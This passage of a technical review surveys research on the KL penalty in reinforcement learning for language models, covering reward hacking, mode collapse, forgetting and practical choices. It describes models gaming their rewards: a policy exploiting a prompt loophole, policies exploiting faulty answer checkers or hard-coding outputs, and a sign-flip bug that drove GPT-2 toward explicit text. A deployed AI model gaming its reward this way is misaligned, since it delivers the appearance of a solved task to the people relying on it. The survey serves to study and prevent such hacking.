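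Real training can turn out worse than this calculation suggests, because a network that learns a trick on hard problems may also use it on easy ones. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole that let the model earn the reward without solving the problem. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. The true reward, measured on prompts without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, then dropped to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two.

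A penalty this weak could hardly have prevented that. Even if the reference model used the loophole only once in a billion responses, a policy that always used it would diverge from the reference by 20.7 nats, and the penalty would subtract only 0.02 points of reward. The experiment therefore shows how quickly a policy can learn an exploit that the penalty barely discourages, but it does not test whether a stronger penalty would have helped.

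### Token probabilities and consequences

The penalty depends on how improbable an action is under the reference model, not on the action's consequences. If deleting a temporary folder and deleting the test suite are equally unlikely under the reference model, a coding agent receives the same penalty for making either one common.

Small changes can also add up over many steps. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan illustrate this in *Correlated Proxies* with a simulated insulin dispenser whose proxy reward gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. The trained policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so their choices look similar, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* also proves that, in general, almost no penalty based only on actions can guarantee an improvement in the true reward.

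They propose penalising changes in a policy's *occupancy measure* instead, which records how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there. They also replace the KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the policy's average of μ/μ_base − 1, where μ and μ_base are the two occupancy measures. This choice leads to a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the base policy, and measure each reward in its own standard deviations there. Then

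true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ) / r

For example, with a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² of 1, a proxy gain of 1 standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. If the proxy gain is under 0.6, the formula does not guarantee any improvement.

They compared the penalties in four simulated environments. In traffic control, the proxy rewards average speed, which a policy can raise by having cars block the on-ramps. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions. In the gardening task, all the tomatoes appear watered to a robot standing in the sprinkler. For each method, the table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

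| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on states and actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.7 | −11.2 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented the worst outcomes in all four tasks, but it gave no real improvement over the base policy on the glucose and pandemic tasks. Penalising states and actions together did better in all four. On the glucose task, the χ² version of this combined penalty achieved most of the possible gain, judged against a policy trained directly on the true reward, which scored −43.4. On the pandemic task, such a policy scored −2.65, and every penalty fell far short of that. Penalties on states alone were less consistent, and in traffic control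 the χ² version scored −2.18, well below the ordinary KL penalty.

The comparison makes every penalty look somewhat better than it would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose each penalty's strength, and a developer normally can't measure the true reward. The new penalties are also harder to use, because the divergence between occupancy measures can't be calculated directly. Laidlaw and colleagues estimated it by training a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour.

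For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two approaches are the same, because the whole reply counts as one action and the prompt is the only state. A fifth experiment, on chat, therefore tested only the choice of divergence. The true reward was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 without a penalty. The difference between χ² and KL is small relative to the variation between KL runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.27, against 0.07 for χ².

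The χ² divergence penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses much more heavily. If a response becomes 1,000 times as probable, the logarithm in the KL divergence is 6.9, whereas the corresponding term in χ² is 999. The policy in the heavy-tail example has a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats from the reference but a χ² divergence of about one million. Applying the KL penalty to visited states instead would not help in that example, because Kwa and colleagues' result also covers that penalty.

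Laidlaw and colleagues expected the distinction to become important for language models that hold long conversations or use tools. Their experiments did not include such agents, so it is still unclear whether an occupancy penalty would work at that scale.

### Concentration on a few answers

Even when the reward is accurate, the optimal policy can produce much less varied outputs than developers want. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025) that the objective itself often causes this, so better optimisation would not fix it.

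Their argument rests on the ratio of two responses' probabilities under the optimal policy, which depends only on the responses' reference probabilities, their rewards and β. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model but one scores 0.1 higher, then at β = 0.001 the optimal policy makes the higher-scoring one e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. If both score the same, a correct response that is 15 times less likely than the other under the reference model stays 15 times less likely, whatever β is.

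When the higher-scoring of two answers is the rarer one under the reference, a single value of β makes them equally likely, as in the three-answer example. That value is the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability. In one of the paper's simulations, two good answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95 under the reference, which gives β = 0.25 / 1.90, or about 0.13. As expected, the trained policy switched from the more common answer to the higher-scoring one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

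Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards of all responses that score at least some threshold τ. Among these, it picks as an anchor the response z that the reference finds most likely. Every good response y then gets the reward

r(z) + β · ( ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y) )

Substituting this into the formula for π* cancels π_ref(y), so all good responses become equally probable. At β = 0.1, the solution that was 15 times rarer than the anchor gets 0.1 × ln 15 = 0.27 points more than the anchor. Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues report that the method improved both quality and diversity for language models and models that generate molecules.

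MARA is risky when the reward is exploitable, because it stops the penalty from holding back any response whose reward is above the threshold. In the three-answer example with β = 1 and τ = 1, the good answer is the anchor, and MARA raises the exploit's reward from 5 to 6.7. The exploit's share then rises from 9% to 35%, equal to the good answer's share. MARA is therefore better suited to tasks where a high score reliably means a good answer.

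Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of variety. *Beyond Mode Collapse* argues that reverse KL causes it by reinforcing the first successful answer that training finds, and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also recommends replacing reverse KL with other divergences. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the cause is the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL term only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that each outcome's probability ends up proportional to its reward.

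GX-Chen and colleagues respond to the first view by arguing that the direction of the divergence matters most when a model is too inflexible to match its target. A flexible model can match a varied target with either direction, and a forward KL penalty also leaves equally rewarded answers in their original ratio. But this argument concerns the end point of training, and most runs stop earlier. In Zhang and Ba's search experiments, forward KL kept outputs more varied for most of training, which suggests that the direction can matter before that point.

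### Gradient regularisation

In February 2026, Ackermann and colleagues proposed replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the gradient. They argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change in the response greatly changes its score. Favouring flatter regions should avoid these peaks without tying the policy to the reference. Their reference resets also seemed to favour flatter regions.

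The method calculates the gradient g₁, moves the weights a tiny distance ε along it, and calculates a second gradient, g₂, on the same responses. The update then uses

g₁ + γ · (g₂ − g₁) / ε

where γ sets the strength. The second calculation raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small next to the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses. All the models in the table are from the Qwen 2.5 family. For instructions, the figures are win rates against reference responses, and for school mathematics they are test accuracy.

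| Task | Model size | KL penalty | Gradient penalty | Values of β tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 0.5 billion | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5 |
| General instructions | 1.5 billion | 27.6% | 29.2% | 5 |
| General instructions | 3 billion | 52.8% | 59.2% | 2 |
| Mathematics, program checks answers | 0.5 billion | 44.2% | 56.2% | 1 |
| Mathematics, program checks answers | 1.5 billion | 72.4% | 75.7% | 1 |
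| Mathematics, language model as judge | 0.5 billion | 24.2% | 41.0% | 1 |
| Mathematics, language model as judge | 1.5 billion | 55.5% | 67.8% | 1 |

The gradient penalty outperformed the KL penalty in every comparison, but its lead was smallest, at 1.6 percentage points, where the KL penalty was best tuned, with five values of β. Ackermann and colleagues repeated that 1.5-billion-parameter instruction experiment from the start two more times, and the gradient penalty led by 3.2 and 1.7 points. In the mathematics runs, they reused the strengths of both penalties from the earlier experiments without tuning them, and they used a higher learning rate with the gradient penalty.

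The KL baseline was also at a disadvantage because Ackermann and colleagues put the KL estimate in the loss, as GRPO does, and that version responds weakly to newly amplified exploits. They did not compare against the k1 estimator in the reward, which might have done better.

On Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the gradient penalty did worse than the KL penalty. The best of several gradient penalty settings had a win rate of 58.4%, while the tuned KL penalty had reached 62.2%. The 58.4% comes from a single run, so this is weak evidence that the gradient penalty's advantage depends on the task.

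### Advantage sign robustness

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, April 2026) keeps the KL penalty and adds a check on each response. A response's *advantage* is its reward minus the average reward for its group. Training makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, so a reward model error that turns a bad response's advantage positive reinforces that response.

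The method estimates how easily this could happen. A reward model typically turns a response into a list of numbers, h, and multiplies these by a final set of weights to get the score. The smallest change in those final weights that could flip the sign is

Δ = |advantage| / ‖h − average h of the group‖

The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. For example, with ε = 0.2, a response with an advantage of 2 and a distance of 4 from the group's average has Δ = 2/4 = 0.5, so its advantage shrinks to 1.2. A response with an advantage of 0.3 and a distance of 3 has Δ = 0.3/3 = 0.1, so its advantage becomes −0.3. The method sets ε for each batch so that the advantages of a set fraction of responses, between 10% and 50% in the experiments, change sign.

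The table shows win rates at the end of training, with a stronger reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge.

| Task | Policy | Before training | KL penalty alone | With sign check | Values of β tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia, 1 billion | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% | 6 |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% | 6 |
| Summaries | Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% | 1 |
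| Summaries | Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% | 1 |
| Instructions | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% | 6 |
| Instructions | Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% | 1 |

The largest gap, 39 points for the smallest model, is mostly due to when training stopped. At its best point during training, the KL run had a win rate of 55.8%, compared with 62.1% for the new method. A developer who monitored quality and stopped the KL run at its best would have gained about 6 points from the sign check. It is still useful not to have to find the best time to stop, since developers may not have an independent measure of quality during training.

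The tuning tried six values of β (0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2), but none in the range from 0.03 to 0.08 that Ackermann and colleagues searched when they got 62.2% with the same model and task. Ackermann and colleagues also trained their reward model on more than twice as many comparisons, so β may not explain the whole difference. On the instruction task, the runs with a KL penalty finished with lower scores than the starting model, so a penalty strong enough to prevent any learning would have scored higher.

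The new method helped less when the reward model was better. When Ono and colleagues generated five times as many comparisons, the KL penalty alone reached 63.3% with the smallest model, and the best setting of the new method reached 68.0%. Retraining the reward model on the policy's current outputs raised the KL result from 21.0% to 57.6% without the sign check and to 62.3% with it.

The KL penalty was still necessary with the sign check. At β = 0.001, the true reward collapsed with or without the check. The check is also unlikely to stop an exploit that the reward model consistently favours. If longer replies get much higher scores, their advantages are large and the signs of those advantages are hard to flip, so training would continue to reinforce longer replies.

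### Trusted-direction projection

Deng and colleagues, whose loophole experiment appeared in May 2026, instead limit the directions in which training can change the model's weights. They first train briefly on clean examples and use singular value decomposition to find the main directions of the resulting change in the weights. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each gradient that lies along those directions.

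They chose this approach after comparing a clean run with one that hacked its reward. Between steps 20 and 80, the main direction of change stayed fairly constant in the clean run, with an average similarity of around 0.8, where 1 means identical. In the hacking run, the average was roughly 0.2 lower, and the similarity fell below 0.1 in some layers.

On the mathematics problems with the loophole, they compared three versions of the projection with KL-penalised training alone, with gradient regularisation, and with sharpness-aware minimisation, another method that favours flat regions. The figures are true rewards, measured on prompts without the loophole.

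| Method | Peak | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty alone | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Projection, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Every run, including the projected ones, used an untuned KL coefficient of 0.001. The results therefore show that the projection helps when the KL penalty is very weak, but not how the projection compares with a stronger penalty. This preliminary workshop paper covers one model and one kind of loophole. The run with a single direction avoided hacking for all 400 steps, but the runs with 5 and 10 directions did so for only about 200.

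Gradient regularisation failed here, although it had worked well when a language model acted as judge. Ackermann and colleagues had warned that their method could favour a region where the reward is flat but wrong. A loophole that works on every prompt may create such a region, because small changes to the response would not affect the reward. The projection avoids this problem by relying on clean examples, so to use it a developer needs training data that does not teach the exploit.

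## Whether to keep the penalty when programs check the answers

Developers who train models on mathematics or code often use a very weak KL penalty or none at all. One reason for the penalty is that a learned reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the data the reward model was trained on. A program that compares a final number with the known solution does not have this problem, because it works equally well whatever text surrounds the number.

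DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used programs to check answers for the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It had found that policies hack learned reward models in large-scale training, and retraining those models takes a lot of computation. It still needed learned rewards for general requests, but used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking. The first stage used a KL coefficient of 0.001, and the final stage kept most of the first stage's settings, so a penalty of about that size probably did not prevent the hacking.

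Long reasoning also makes a given β more restrictive, because the divergence is a sum over tokens. Suppose the policy differs from the reference by 0.01 nats per token. A 50-token summary then diverges by 0.5 nats and a 5,000-token solution by 50. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.05 points for the summary and 5 for the solution, although a correct answer earns only 1. At β = 0.001, the penalty for the solution is 0.05 points.

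A model's reasoning can change a great deal in training. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew steadily longer, and it began to revisit its earlier steps.

### DAPO's argument for removal

In *DAPO* (March 2025), Yu, Zhang and colleagues argued briefly for removing the penalty when programs check the answers. They say that training on human preferences is supposed to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started. A model that learns long chains of thought can diverge a lot from its initial version, so they consider the restriction unnecessary.

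Some of the drift may be useless or harmful, so the divergence alone does not justify the conclusion. In principle, a policy can also solve problems reliably without diverging far from the reference. By the ln(1/q) formula given earlier, a policy that always solves a problem needs a divergence of only 1.8 nats if the reference solves it 16% of the time, and 13.8 nats if the reference solves it once in a million attempts. The closest such policy produces only the reference's correct solutions, in their original proportions. Real training also changes how the model writes, for instance by making it check its work, and the penalty applies to those changes whether or not they help. This is a better argument for weakening the penalty than for removing it.

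The experiments in *DAPO* don't settle the question either. Yu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on 17,000 mathematics problems. Ordinary GRPO reached 30% on AIME 2024, and five changes, added one after another, raised this to 50%:

| Training method | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + allowing larger increases in a token's probability | 38% |
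| + penalising overlong responses | 41% |
| + giving every token equal weight in the loss | 42% |
| + skipping problems that the policy always or never solves | 50% |

Removing the KL penalty is not one of the five changes, and the results do not show whether the ordinary GRPO run used the penalty. Comparison with DeepSeek's result for a model of this size, 47%, cannot isolate the penalty's effect, because the two training methods differ in other ways.

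Yu and colleagues also made their answer check unusually reliable by having a language model rewrite the problems so that every answer was a whole number. One problem originally had the answer 11 − 2√6. The new version asked for k + m + n, where the original answer has the form k − m√n, so the program only had to check for 19. Their case for removing the penalty is weaker for tasks such as programming, where a set of tests may miss many kinds of wrong solution.

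### How a strong penalty can block exploration

In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied a task in which the policy has to depart from the reference at a few specific tokens. They trained a small GPT-2 model (85 million parameters) from scratch to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step in a fixed format. They then used reinforcement learning to extend this to eight digits, with a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 49% of the problems in which both numbers had eight digits.

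Most failures came from "critical tokens", where a mistake always led to a wrong result. While copying an eight-digit number, the model tended to treat it as a shorter one, for example by closing a bracket where it should have written a comma and another digit. The pretrained model was also much less certain at these tokens than elsewhere.

Their remedy was to weaken the penalty wherever the pretrained model is uncertain. They measured certainty as

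J = (H_max − H) / H_max

where H is the entropy of the pretrained model's next-token distribution and H_max is the largest value it could have. J is 1 when the model is sure of the next token and 0 when all tokens are equally likely. The modified penalty multiplies each token's log-ratio by J raised to a power, which was 150 in the main experiment. A token with a certainty of 0.999 keeps 86% of its penalty. At 0.87, roughly the level of the critical tokens in the seven-digit model, about a billionth remains.

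The probability of the right choice at critical tokens often fell back to its starting level with the standard penalty, but with the modified penalty it rose and stayed high, and the model became better at eight-digit addition. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because when Vassoyan and colleagues averaged nine runs for each of several exponents, the modified penalty did only slightly better for exponents from 10 to 500, and the error margins were wide.

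Despite the paper's title, none of the reported runs left the penalty out. The KL coefficient β was 5, which is 5,000 times the value in *DeepSeek-R1*. The formula for pass-or-fail rewards implies that the best policy at β = 5 would raise a success rate of 49% to only 54%, whereas the best policy at β = 0.001 would almost always succeed. The experiment therefore supports the view that a strong penalty can block learning, but it provides little evidence about a weak one.

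Some penalty may even have been useful, because performance dropped drastically at an exponent of 10,000. At that exponent, a token with a certainty of 0.999 would keep less than a ten-thousandth of its penalty, so only the most certain tokens would still have been meaningfully restrained.

Weakening the penalty at uncertain tokens is risky when the reward can be exploited. A coding model may be uncertain at the point where it starts either to solve a problem or to hard-code the expected output. The weaker penalty would make both choices easier to reinforce.

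### Checks that pass wrong answers

Programs make mistakes too, and a policy can learn to exploit them. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses the effect of a KL penalty in a simplified model with several right and several wrong answers and an unreliable checker. Let p be the policy's total probability of giving a wrong answer, and let ℓ = ln(p / (1 − p)) be the corresponding log-odds. If the penalty applies only to the split between right and wrong answers, it changes ℓ at the rate

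−β · (ℓ − ℓ_ref)

The penalty pulls the model's share of wrong answers back towards the reference's share, whether the model has become better or worse. If the reference is wrong 70% of the time, the penalty pulls about as strongly on a model that has improved to 20% as on one that has worsened to 95%.

Whether the policy improves then depends mainly on the checker. The formula for the best penalised policy implies that training multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the rate at which wrong answers pass minus the rate at which right answers pass. If right answers pass 90% of the time and wrong ones 10%, Δ is −0.8, and wrong answers nearly disappear at any small β despite the checker's errors. If wrong answers pass 5 percentage points more often than right ones (Δ = 0.05), their odds rise by a factor of 3.5 at β = 0.04 and e⁵⁰ at β = 0.001. Even a low average pass rate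 for wrong answers doesn't rule out an exploit, because a single kind of wrong answer that always passes can come to dominate the policy's output even if the checker rejects almost all the others.

Moya and colleagues point out that the penalty can guarantee a low rate of hacking only if the reference rarely hacks and the divergence stays small. For example, if the reference exploits the checker in 0.1% of its responses and the policy diverges from it by at most 0.1 nats, the policy can exploit the checker in at most 3.7% of its responses. At 6.9 nats the limit is 100%, so the penalty no longer guarantees anything. In a 5,000-token response, an average divergence of only 0.0014 nats per token is enough to reach 6.9 nats.

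A penalty weak enough to allow long reasoning is therefore usually too weak to rule out an exploit. Developers who train on long responses have to rely mainly on better checks, perhaps along with methods such as gradient regularisation. The penalty offers more protection when responses are short and the reference model already solves many of the problems.

### Drift and forgetting

Loss of earlier skills is a stronger reason to limit drift in this kind of training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on three language tasks (mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use) and a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty.

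For each task, they trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, instruction following and coding. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the benchmark scores, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses on the benchmarks.

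The R² of 0.96 that Lambert cites comes from a much smaller experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-layer network to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even and to recognise items of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. A quadratic function of the forward KL divergence, measured on the digit task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The figure was 93% for reverse KL, the direction that the usual penalty limits, and between 34% and 58% for measures of how much the weights had changed. In the experiments with language models, forward KL accounted for 71%, so the link between drift and forgetting there is fairly strong but far from exact.

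Another test suggests that the distance matters more than the training method. In the digit task, any even digit was an acceptable label for an even number, so many sets of labels were correct. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which of these sets was closest to the original network's predictions and used it for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot even less than the ones trained by reinforcement learning.

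Reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model even without a penalty because the policy learns from its own samples. Each update reweights responses that the policy already produces, while supervised examples can pull it towards text that it would never have written. A comparison of four training methods on a chemistry task supported this explanation. The two methods that used the model's own samples drifted less than the two that used fixed examples, whether or not a method also trained on wrong answers.

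For pass-or-fail rewards, Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, this kind of training converges to the perfectly accurate policy closest to the starting model. If the network can represent the policy described earlier, which keeps only the reference's correct solutions in their original proportions, then that is the closest one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that, as β approaches zero, a KL penalty selects this same policy. It treats the penalty as necessary for selecting that policy, because all perfectly accurate policies earn the same reward.

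Real training probably falls between these two views. Yu and colleagues found that early GRPO runs soon gave nearly identical responses to some problems, so the policy had not kept the reference's proportions. But the language models in *RL's Razor* forgot very little, even without a penalty.

*RL's Razor* therefore gives clearer support for measuring drift than for adding a penalty. Its experiments do not compare reinforcement learning with and without the penalty, and each model learned a single task. Shenfeld and colleagues say that the relationship is still unknown for the largest models. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a model trained without the penalty in its reasoning stage, and reports that training for different goals in succession could erode skills from earlier stages.

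### What developers report

*GLM-5* gives speed as the reason for removing the penalty. To recover lost skills, its developers added a final stage in which checkpoints from earlier stages act as teachers. The new model writes a response, and each token's advantage is

ln( π_teacher / π )

This is the k1 estimate with its sign reversed and a teacher in place of the reference, so the last stage amounts to training with a KL penalty as the only reward. The model can move freely while it learns, and the last stage then pulls it back towards its earlier versions.

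DeepSeek kept the penalty but made it weak. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with a coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, for a total of 26 rounds. If every round had reached its optimum, the result would have matched a single run with a coefficient of about 0.00004, so the penalty mostly limited how fast the policy drifted. A developer could instead keep the original reference and lower the coefficient in each round. With a learned reward model, Ackermann and colleagues found that such a schedule did better than a fixed coefficient but not as well as resetting the reference.

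*DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) keeps the penalty, with the corrected estimator described earlier, and reports that the best strength varies by subject. In mathematics, a relatively weak penalty or none can give better results. DeepSeek has experience with large runs, and its report directly supports dropping the penalty in mathematics, but it includes no coefficients or comparison. DeepSeek also trained reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in one stage, partly to avoid the forgetting that separate stages can cause.

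For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each subject, using GRPO with settings close to those of its earlier models. It then replaced the combined reinforcement learning stage with distillation, in which one model learns from more than ten specialists by minimising

Σ wᵢ · KL(π, πᵢ)

where πᵢ is a specialist and wᵢ its weight. DeepSeek calculates each divergence over the full vocabulary because estimates from single tokens were noisy and often made training unstable. This stage cannot correct a specialist that has learned to exploit its reward, since the final model learns to imitate the exploit as well.

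Some smaller projects drop the penalty for practical reasons. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trained a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped it because the two available H100 processors did not have enough memory for both the policy and a reference model.

A paper can print the KL penalty in its training formula even if the project didn't use it. *DeepTool* (2026) includes the term in its training objective but lists its coefficient as 0.0, which removes the penalty. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) also prints the term, but that alone doesn't show whether the penalty was used. The symbol β can also mislead. In *GLM-5*, β = 2 limits the mismatch between the software that writes responses and the software that trains on them, and is unrelated to a KL penalty.

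Most closed laboratories do not disclose whether they use the penalty. Yu and colleagues complained in 2025 that reports on leading reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, xAI's Grok 3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, left out the training recipe. Published choices about the penalty may therefore not be typical of the strongest models.

### Choosing for a particular run

| Condition | Choice | Reason |
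|---|---|---|
| A learned reward model scores some of the responses | Keep | Its accuracy falls as the policy drifts |
| The check is exploitable, responses are short and the reference rarely cheats | Keep | A small divergence can keep cheating rare |
| Responses come from policies several updates old | Keep | Shah and colleagues' runs were unstable without a penalty |
| Training has several stages, and earlier skills matter | Keep a weak penalty, or distil from earlier checkpoints at the end | Drift predicts forgetting |
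| The reference is unsure or wrong at decisive tokens | Weaken, at least at those tokens | A strong penalty restores the old mistakes |
| The KL term dominates the loss and progress has stalled | Weaken, or reset the reference | The policy can start to change again |
| The check is reliable, reasoning is long and other skills matter little | Drop | The penalty mostly discourages useful change |
| The reference does not fit in memory | Drop, and test old skills during training | The tests can reveal forgetting without a reference |

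## Using the penalty to keep text readable

Some rewards measure only one property of a text, such as cheerfulness. Training on such a reward alone gives a policy no incentive to write grammatical sentences or stay on the subject. A KL penalty can provide that incentive by discouraging the policy from diverging from the reference policy, which already gives most of its probability to grammatical text that fits the prompt.

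### Melodies and molecules

Jaques and colleagues used the penalty this way in 2017. They first trained a small network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. Its melodies wandered, and 63% of the notes belonged to excessively long repeats. They then trained it further with rewards for following rules of composition, such as staying in key, returning to short motifs and not repeating single notes too often. A melody can follow all these rules and still sound bad, so they used a frozen copy of the original network as the penalty's reference.

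The networks were trained to maximize E[r]/c − KL, which has the same optimum as the usual objective with β = c. For the published melodies c was 0.5, so one point of reward offset 2 nats of divergence. The reward function deducted 100 points for each excessively repeated note, and excessive repetition almost vanished. It added only 3 points for a unique highest note, and the networks produced melodies with one less often after training than before.

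Jaques and colleagues compared three versions. The first added the original network's log-probability for each note to the reward. The second used the full KL penalty, which also rewards entropy. The third had the same objective as the second, but its policy multiplied the original network's probability for each note by a learned factor.

| Share of notes or melodies | Original network | Log-probability only | KL penalty | KL penalty, learned factor |
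|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repeats | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Melodic leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |

A fourth network trained on the composition rules alone. Its notes had an average probability of about 0.026 under the original network, which is what random choice among the 38 possible actions would give. The three versions trained with a reference all stayed closer to the original. Across 192 ratings, listeners preferred the melodies from each of these three to the original network's. They did not hear melodies from the network trained on rules alone, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement depended on the reference.

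The same method worked less well on molecules, which the network wrote as strings of characters. The share of valid strings rose only from 30% to 36%. The model could exploit the first version of the reward by writing the single letter N over and over, or a long chain of carbon atoms, so Jaques and colleagues added rules against both. The final model still tended to generate simple molecules with a lot of carbon, partly because carbon was already very common in the original network's output. The average score of its molecules on a measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42.

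### Labellers who judge only style

Ziegler and colleagues included the penalty in the definition of their two style tasks. They started from a version of GPT-2 they had fine-tuned on books. The model continued excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens for 24 more tokens. Labellers picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations or, in the other task, the most "vividly descriptive". The written instructions did not mention grammar or relevance.

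The reward model also had little chance of learning about grammar by accident. In the main runs, labellers compared only samples from the untuned model, which were mostly fluent, so the data contained little gibberish for them to reject. The KL term therefore had to keep the text coherent and on topic. The KL targets were 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 for sentiment, or 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token.

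With 5,000 comparisons per task, people preferred the trained policy's continuation to the untuned model's for 88% of excerpts in the sentiment task and 86% in the descriptive one. Each figure is based on 1,024 excerpts, with three labellers voting on each. Using 20,000 comparisons instead brought no clear improvement.

These percentages mainly measure style, since that is what the labellers judged. The evidence for readability comes from the printed samples. In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers. One continuation from the sentiment policy begins "The constable stood up and smiled as he saw them", which is fluent, cheerful and on topic.

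### Samples without the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues also published samples from policies trained without a KL penalty. The reward came from a classifier, trained on Amazon reviews, that scored how positive a text was. For every excerpt shown, the policy wrote an exclamation mark followed by "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier's average score for this policy corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text is positive.

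Another run replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards variety, and aimed for an entropy of 30 nats. It reached about the same score. The samples now differed from one another but were still gibberish, and most contained "Love this ride instantly" and the name Liam.

The KL penalty rewards both entropy and text that is likely under the reference model. The entropy run, which used only the entropy half of the penalty, produced varied nonsense. Over 24 tokens, 30 nats is 1.25 nats per token, equivalent to an even choice among about 3.5 tokens at every step, and nothing in the objective favoured tokens that form English sentences. Readability therefore depends on the reward for text that is likely under the reference model.

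### Fluent text with the wrong content

A programming error in the same project separated fluency from content. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. By itself this would usually produce incoherent text, as Ziegler and colleagues note, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The two flips cancelled for the penalty but not for the labellers' preferences, so in effect training maximised

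−E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

The best policy for this objective is the reference reweighted by exp(−r/β), which favours fluent text with the lowest scores. The instructions had told labellers to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller stop a run, as workers on a Toyota production line can.

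The penalty kept the text close to natural language throughout, but it could not distinguish the best fluent continuation from the worst.

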